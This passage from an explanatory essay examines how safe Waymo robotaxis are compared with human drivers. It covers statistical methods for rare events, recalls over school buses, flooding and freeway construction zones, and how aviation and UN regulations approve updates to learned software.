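| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than the human benchmark, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement. The injury figures are based on about 180 crashes, so chance affects them much less.

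*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this comparison, covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with injuries were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (95% interval 87–99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76–98%). The 87–99% interval still leaves a wide range for the remaining injury crash rate, from 1% to 13% of the human rate. Waymo was not significantly worse than the human benchmark in any crash type.

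Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. In the data through June 2026, there were 88 such crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected. A car has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle in front.

### Which human drivers?

A percentage reduction in injuries is only as reliable as the benchmark rate used to calculate it. Waymo's injury rate varies little between its five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the variation in Waymo's apparent advantage therefore comes from the benchmark.

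Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage figures, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. The company publishes its data for others to check, and US regulators require it to report its crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*, but they also had to use Waymo's mileage figures because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage.

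They read the official reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, because for most of the period robotaxi companies had to report any contact, while human drivers often don't report minor damage. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

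Both studies find a reduction, but they don't always agree on its size. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Their figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds unreported crashes. With their benchmark and their stricter count of Waymo's crashes, the reduction in San Francisco is 76%, compared with Waymo's 90%.

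The correction for underreporting explains only part of Waymo's overall advantage. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

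The *street mix* is harder to adjust for. Waymo's adjustment accounts for location but not time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues did not weight by street, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes they counted happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Slower streets could account for some of the difference, especially in severe crashes. Both studies also exclude *freeways*, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so neither measures how safe its cars are at 65 mph.

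Robotaxis also drive empty, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by just as much.

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Drivers of newer cars are a somewhat higher standard. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which is one of the few checks that needs no mileage data. Its findings are consistent with the insurance study, but they cannot show how many crashes happen per mile.

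Deaths are still too few for a firm conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million miles, but by the rule of three, the upper bound is still 6 per 100 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million. At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo could have had at most one to show a lower rate in the usual 95% test, and a fair test would probably be harder still because its streets are slower than average. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small.

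### Making rare events common

Engineers can use *importance sampling* in a simulator, making dangerous events happen more often and then correcting the risk estimate for the change. Suppose a car passes a parked van, a child runs out on one pass in 100,000, and the car hits the child in 10% of those cases. The collision rate is then one in a million passes. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 collisions, which would require about 96 million simulated passes without importance sampling.

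Now let the child run out on half of the passes. This is 50,000 times too often, so each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of a collision. In 2,000 passes the child runs out about 1,000 times and the car hits the child about 100 times. The estimate is

100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000 = 1 in a million

The answer is the same and about as precise, with roughly 48,000 times fewer passes.

Longer simulations involve chance at every time step, and each run's weight is the product of the corrections for all its steps. A few runs can therefore have enormous weights and dominate the result. The engineer also has to know which events to make more common. If the new simulation makes children frequent but cyclists even rarer than before, it may miss the main cause of crashes and still produce a small, stable estimate of the risk.

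*Adaptive stress testing* searches for dangerous events automatically. A reinforcement learner controls gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other people, rather than the car itself. It receives a reward for causing a collision, minus a penalty that grows as the events it uses become less likely. It therefore loses less reward for using two independent events that each have a probability of 1 in 100, and so a joint probability of 1 in 10,000, than for using a single event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search can produce a plausible crash whose causes engineers can study and fix. It doesn't estimate the crash rate, and dangerous events may exist even if it finds none. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites related work by Feng, Sun and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to validate the safety of autonomous vehicles.

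Both methods rely on the simulator being accurate, as did the simulated encounters that produced the risk ratio for ACAS X. If children actually run out on one pass in 10,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, and running the simulation a million more times will not reveal the error. The 20% margin covers only random variation in the simulated runs. One partial check is to have the simulator predict events that are common enough to count on real roads, such as hard braking or minor scrapes. If it gets those wrong, there is little reason to trust its figure for deaths.

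### A new version before the miles are in

These calculations all assume that the rate stays the same while the evidence builds up. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, and the software changes sooner than that. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because, it says, dividing them would leave too little data for each.

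Pooling data across software versions can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version drives 32 million miles in eight weeks and has about seven serious crashes, the same rate as human drivers. Adding these to the three crashes in the earlier record gives a pooled rate of 0.03 per million miles. That is still 85% below the human benchmark, even though the cars now on the road are no safer than human drivers.

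A rise in the new version's crash rate would be easier to detect for injury crashes overall than for those with serious injuries. At the old rate, about 21 crashes with an injury of any kind would be expected in 32 million miles. If the rate doubled, there would be about 43, and the change would be obvious. For crashes with serious injuries, doubling the rate would raise the expected number from 0.35 to 0.7. The chance of seeing none would fall only from 70% to 49%, so the doubling would probably go unnoticed.

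If the new version has no serious crashes in those eight weeks, the upper bound on its serious crash rate is 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human rate. Eight weeks can therefore be enough to show that an update is safer than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the version it replaced.

The published totals allow a rough check on recent versions. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles and a 95% reduction at 271 million miles. Each figure implies a total of about three serious crashes, so the latest 100 million miles seem to have added few or none. This is good evidence that the updates in that period did not make the cars much worse. The total could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

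Evidence from an earlier version may still apply after an update that changes little that matters to safety. The FAA requires at least an assessment of whether the existing safety analysis still applies to a modified aircraft. For complex systems whose failures could be severe, it accepts similarity to another system as the main evidence only if the two are alike in every relevant feature of their design and use. That is hard to establish for a retrained network, which can have the same structure as the old one but different weights throughout, so it makes more sense to compare what the two versions do.

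Suppose engineers run both versions on recorded traffic and find that they act differently, in a way that could matter, on one mile in 1,000. The old version's safety record still applies to the other 999. To keep the serious-crash rate from rising by more than 0.01 per million miles, the new version can have at most one extra serious crash per 100,000 miles on which the two differ. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 such miles without a serious crash, instead of 300 million ordinary miles. The fleet would still have to drive 300 million miles on the road to encounter that many, so engineers would need to recreate them in a simulator or on a test track, with the limitations of those methods.

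Insurers use *credibility weighting* to average old and new claims while giving the old ones less weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this to vehicles that move into a new operating domain. For example, an insurer might treat 271 million old miles at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles as if they were only 30 million. If the new version then has ten injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, the combined estimate is 0.75 per million miles. The figure of 30 million is a judgement, and it should be much smaller when the roads change as well as the software, because a record from city streets in Phoenix and Los Angeles is very weak evidence of how safe the vehicle will be on a freeway in snow.

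## Who checks a system again after it has learned something new?

For robotaxis in the United States, the company that trained the software mostly decides whether the evidence for a new version is good enough before it carries passengers, and the government can step in afterwards. In aviation, a regulator normally has to agree before the change goes into service.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, does not approve vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates possible defects, as the agency explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A company that finds a safety defect must report it and provide a remedy. This counts as a *recall* even if the remedy is a software download.

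States can require companies to get approval in advance. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Waymo to operate in the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). But that approval covered where the cars may drive, and Waymo itself judges whether a new version of its software is ready.

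### Two training loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company improves its driving policy, which it calls the Driver. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts from the fleet's real trips:

1. The Critic, a learned model that grades driving, searches the fleet's records for poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and adds them to the training data.
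3. The retrained Driver goes through tests in the simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The Driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but it also makes a common-cause failure possible. If the foundation model gives too little weight to a certain kind of temporary road sign, the Driver may ignore the sign, the simulator may leave it out and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* acknowledges a related danger, that without a rigorous Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The Critic has the advantage of hindsight, since a recording shows what happened next. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities,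 which doesn't pass through the foundation model.

On the road, a separate validation layer checks every path that the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop". It resembles the safety monitors in the Simplex architecture, but Simplex relies on a program simple enough to verify, whereas Waymo's layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check can probably recognise violations that no short formula describes, but engineers need evidence that both the check and the Driver work, and they need new evidence whenever they retrain either one. The layer may also make some of the same mistakes as the Driver, because the part of the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them.

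Waymo conducts a release review for safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicle types. Its paper *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company assesses readiness against twelve criteria, including performance in the planned location, known risks and the monitoring needed to catch new ones. A Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision, and the remaining risk must stay within targets set beforehand. Waymo published the criteria so that others could examine them, but it still chooses the targets, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed.

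### An update that taught the cars to pass school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis broke this rule, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces one cause to a software release dated 20 August 2025.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this behaviour until it was combined with the new predictions. Better predictions of traffic in general may well have looked like an improvement in testing.

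| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then continues while the stop arm is out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent update outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches all the cars in stages |
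| 20 November | Austin's school district reports five violations since 5 November |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to recall 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December – 12 January 2026 | Four more violations bring Austin's total to 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Waymo's monitoring found the first case without a complaint or a traffic ticket, which is how the outer loop should work. NHTSA's investigation began with media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). But the rollout ended 56 days after the first case, and the fleet, driving about 2 million miles a week, covered some 16 million miles in that time.

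The update should have been easy to evaluate afterwards, because the fault was common enough to check without driving hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. If nothing had changed, the chance of two school weeks passing without a citation would have been only about 3%.

Waymo did not achieve the two weeks without violations. Some of the violations in the first half of November may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for four hours of tests with two robotaxis. The district's transport director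 told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the tests (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

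The car had correctly stopped and requested help. Retraining it to stay stopped would not have prevented this incident if a person's wrong answer could still override that decision. A review of the update therefore needs to cover the remote assistants, the questions they receive and how the car uses their answers, as well as the neural network. For example, the software could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

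There may also have been earlier causes. Atlanta's school district counted six cases from May 2025 onwards, and any before the August release cannot have come from the fault the recall describes.

Waymo's 24 violations were a small share of the more than 7,000 that Austin's cameras recorded. But in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a police official said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Both comparisons are partly unfair. Waymo has many cars on the road, so it has far more chances to break the law than any one person, but the cars all run the same software, so a ticket for one ought to lead to a fix for all of them. Waymo did poorly on the second comparison, which concerns learning from mistakes, for at least two months after it had identified the problem.

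The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the software was reliable, and says that Waymo refused. Granting the request would have taken the cars off the roads for about a third of the day, including both rush hours. A narrower restriction, such as avoiding known bus stops at pick-up times, might have given most of the protection with much less disruption to service.

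NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date, and the agency wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the incidents could have happened between November and March. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of the period without citations. If Waymo is right, NHTSA began examining the remedy about eight months after the violations had largely stopped. The query came too late to protect the children who were boarding those buses, but it may still establish what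 went wrong.

### Water that the car had detected

The flooding recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

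A car therefore has to respond correctly to an unfamiliar hazard as well as detect it. Slowing down is enough for many objects the car is unsure about, but it has to stop if there is deep water ahead. In this case, a monitor that measured only the car's uncertainty could have worked perfectly without preventing the loss.

Waymo restricted operation the same day, using weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim limit took effect much faster than retraining could have, because it relied on Waymo predicting where the water would be rather than on the car judging its depth. The first restrictions were probably too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports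 that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

### The same cones, seven cars

Errors at freeway roadworks proved harder to fix. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

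Seven errors on one day are not independent, because cars with the same policy are likely to fail together. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read them correctly, but the first such error by a self-driving car should count as a warning about the whole fleet. Waymo treated it that way in May and withdrew from freeways the next day.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also added planned closures to its maps and made more remote assistance possible. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

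Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. On 10 November, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic on purpose. The next day, the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in other states.

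Map data can cover a closure that a road authority has planned, but not a police car that starts weaving across the lanes. The June fix may have worked for the situations in its training and tests but missed those that came up in the autumn. The recall reports are not detailed enough to show whether the later failures were new or the old fault again. Waymo alone decided that its cars were ready to return in June. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company must show the state that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return this time.

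A ban also stops the collection of new driving data where it would most improve the policy. Waymo plans to continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. This is slower and more expensive than driverless operation, but the specialist can correct a mistake the car makes near a road crew.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each for 4,488 vehicles. The first was for the closed lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The second was for intersections where police direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An officer's instruction to wait still applies when the officer is hidden, so the software needs some memory of people it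 can no longer see. Waymo had completed the software update for the second recall on 6 November, 13 days before filing it.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had a more serious failure in October 2023. A human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

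The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay in place after such a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Like Waymo, Cruise had judged its system ready, and a rare event exposed the flaw in a rule that was reasonable in most other situations. Waymo could usually correct its software while its fleet kept driving, but Cruise lost the permission it needed to collect further evidence in driverless service.

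Regulators can intervene quickly after a release, but that does not provide a check before it. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Approval before the change

An aircraft's *type certificate* covers one design, including its software. In the United States and Europe, a company that wants to change the design must first classify the change. A change that could appreciably affect airworthiness is major, and the regulator must approve it before the modified aircraft enters service. Companies can handle minor changes themselves under procedures that the regulator has accepted.

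To adapt these rules to neural networks, whose weights engineers cannot trace to requirements, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea of *learning assurance* in two concept papers, published in 2021 and 2024. The checks move to the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model. An applicant has to

1. define the operating domain in measurable terms, such as ranges of speed, light and weather;
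2. show that the training and test data are accurate and cover that domain;
3. document the training process and justify the choices made in it;
4. test how well the model performs on new data and under disturbances; and
5. repeat the verification after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, since conversion can change its output.

The simulated car's braking policy, which had never encountered a pedestrian crossing at ordinary walking pace, would probably have failed at the second step. An assessor could have found that gap without running a test. Learning assurance is weaker against hazards that nobody thought to include in the domain's definition. If that definition omits a police officer who disappears behind a van, the data can cover the whole domain and still leave that case out.

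EASA's concept papers distinguish systems that assist a person (Level 1), systems that work in a team with a person (Level 2), and more advanced automation (Level 3). The guidance so far is for the first two levels and assumes that the model learns before approval and then stays frozen. Learning during operation is outside its scope, and EASA left reinforcement learning for later work. If a company used reinforcement learning to train a policy entirely in a simulator and froze it before the first flight, the policy would meet the requirement to be frozen, but the guidance still wouldn't cover how it was trained.

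In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with a consultation document, NPA 2025-07. It proposes specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics, and ways to comply with them, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It concentrates on Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) or look for patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until that happens, the framework does not specify exactly how the maker of a landing camera, for example, can obtain approval.

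Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning (ARP6983 in the US, ED-324 in Europe). The standard was still in preparation when EASA opened its consultation, and the planned first edition covered only models trained offline. Regulators often accept compliance with such a standard as evidence, so applicants don't each have to negotiate a method.

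The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates *learned* AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can do most of the assurance work for a learned system at the design stage. A learning system would need assurance throughout its operation, because it may have changed within a week of passing its tests. The roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones, but it does not provide a way to certify either kind of system.

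### Between the two systems

Many countries outside the United States require approval for cars too. Under United Nations regulations, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and UN Regulation 156 extends this to software updates. The manufacturer needs an audited process for managing updates and must check whether each one affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. A change to the maps or the music player can go ahead without this step.

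UN Regulation 157 applies the approach to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines tests with an audit of the company's safety management, a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and continued reporting once vehicles are in service. The authority examines how the company decides that an update is safe, so it doesn't have to repeat every test.

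The school-bus release would have been a good test of such a system. It changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, which affects almost every decision the car makes. An authority that relied on the company's description might have approved the release because the change sounded like routine maintenance. Retesting the software against every traffic law might have caught the problem, but only if a test included a bus that appeared about to move.

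### A frozen model and a known fault

Freezing a policy is very useful in practice because everyone knows which version the evidence applies to. The policy cannot drift, and if an update goes wrong, the company can return to the previous version. Airlines did this in November 2025, after Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in its A320 family. EASA required a fix before the affected aircraft carried passengers again, and for most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft, the fix was to reinstall earlier software. Airlines finished most of the work in one weekend. That software was not learned, but the same remedy would work for a frozen network.

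The drawback of freezing a system is that a fault repeats until someone approves the correction. Suppose a fault causes r incidents a week and a review of the fix takes ten weeks. The delay then leads to 10r incidents. Suppose also that an unreviewed fix has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that is just as frequent and takes eight weeks to find and remove. The expected number of incidents from the new fault is 0.1 × 8r = 0.8r. Releasing the fix at once is better unless incidents from the new fault would be more than about 12 times as harmful as those from the old one.

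They could easily be that harmful. A car that wrongly passes a school bus usually hits nobody, but an update that made it misjudge the speed of cyclists would injure people. A 10% chance is not absurd either, since the August 2025 release had gone through Waymo's normal process. The calculation therefore supports releasing a small change quickly when engineers can isolate its effects, and reviewing a retrained network for longer.

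It also leaves out the most useful option: freezing the policy and shrinking its operating domain during the review. Waymo did this within a day for flooded roads and for freeways. The known fault then causes few or no incidents, so there is much less pressure to rush the fix. Keeping robotaxis off a road loses revenue, and it also reduces safety if their passengers switch to human drivers, who crash more often by Waymo's figures. For a few weeks on particular roads, the added risk is probably small. The limit should stay until evidence from outside the training data shows that the fix works, and the autumn incidents suggest that the June limit ended too soon.

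None of this would be enough for a vehicle that learned as it drove, because a reviewer cannot approve each version if a new one exists every second. A reviewer could instead approve a range of behaviour, such as the limits on the adaptive gain of NASA's Moon rocket. This is feasible for a single number, but nobody yet has a comparable way to describe the permitted range for a neural network with millions of weights, so a fixed policy behind a separately verified monitor is easier to approve.
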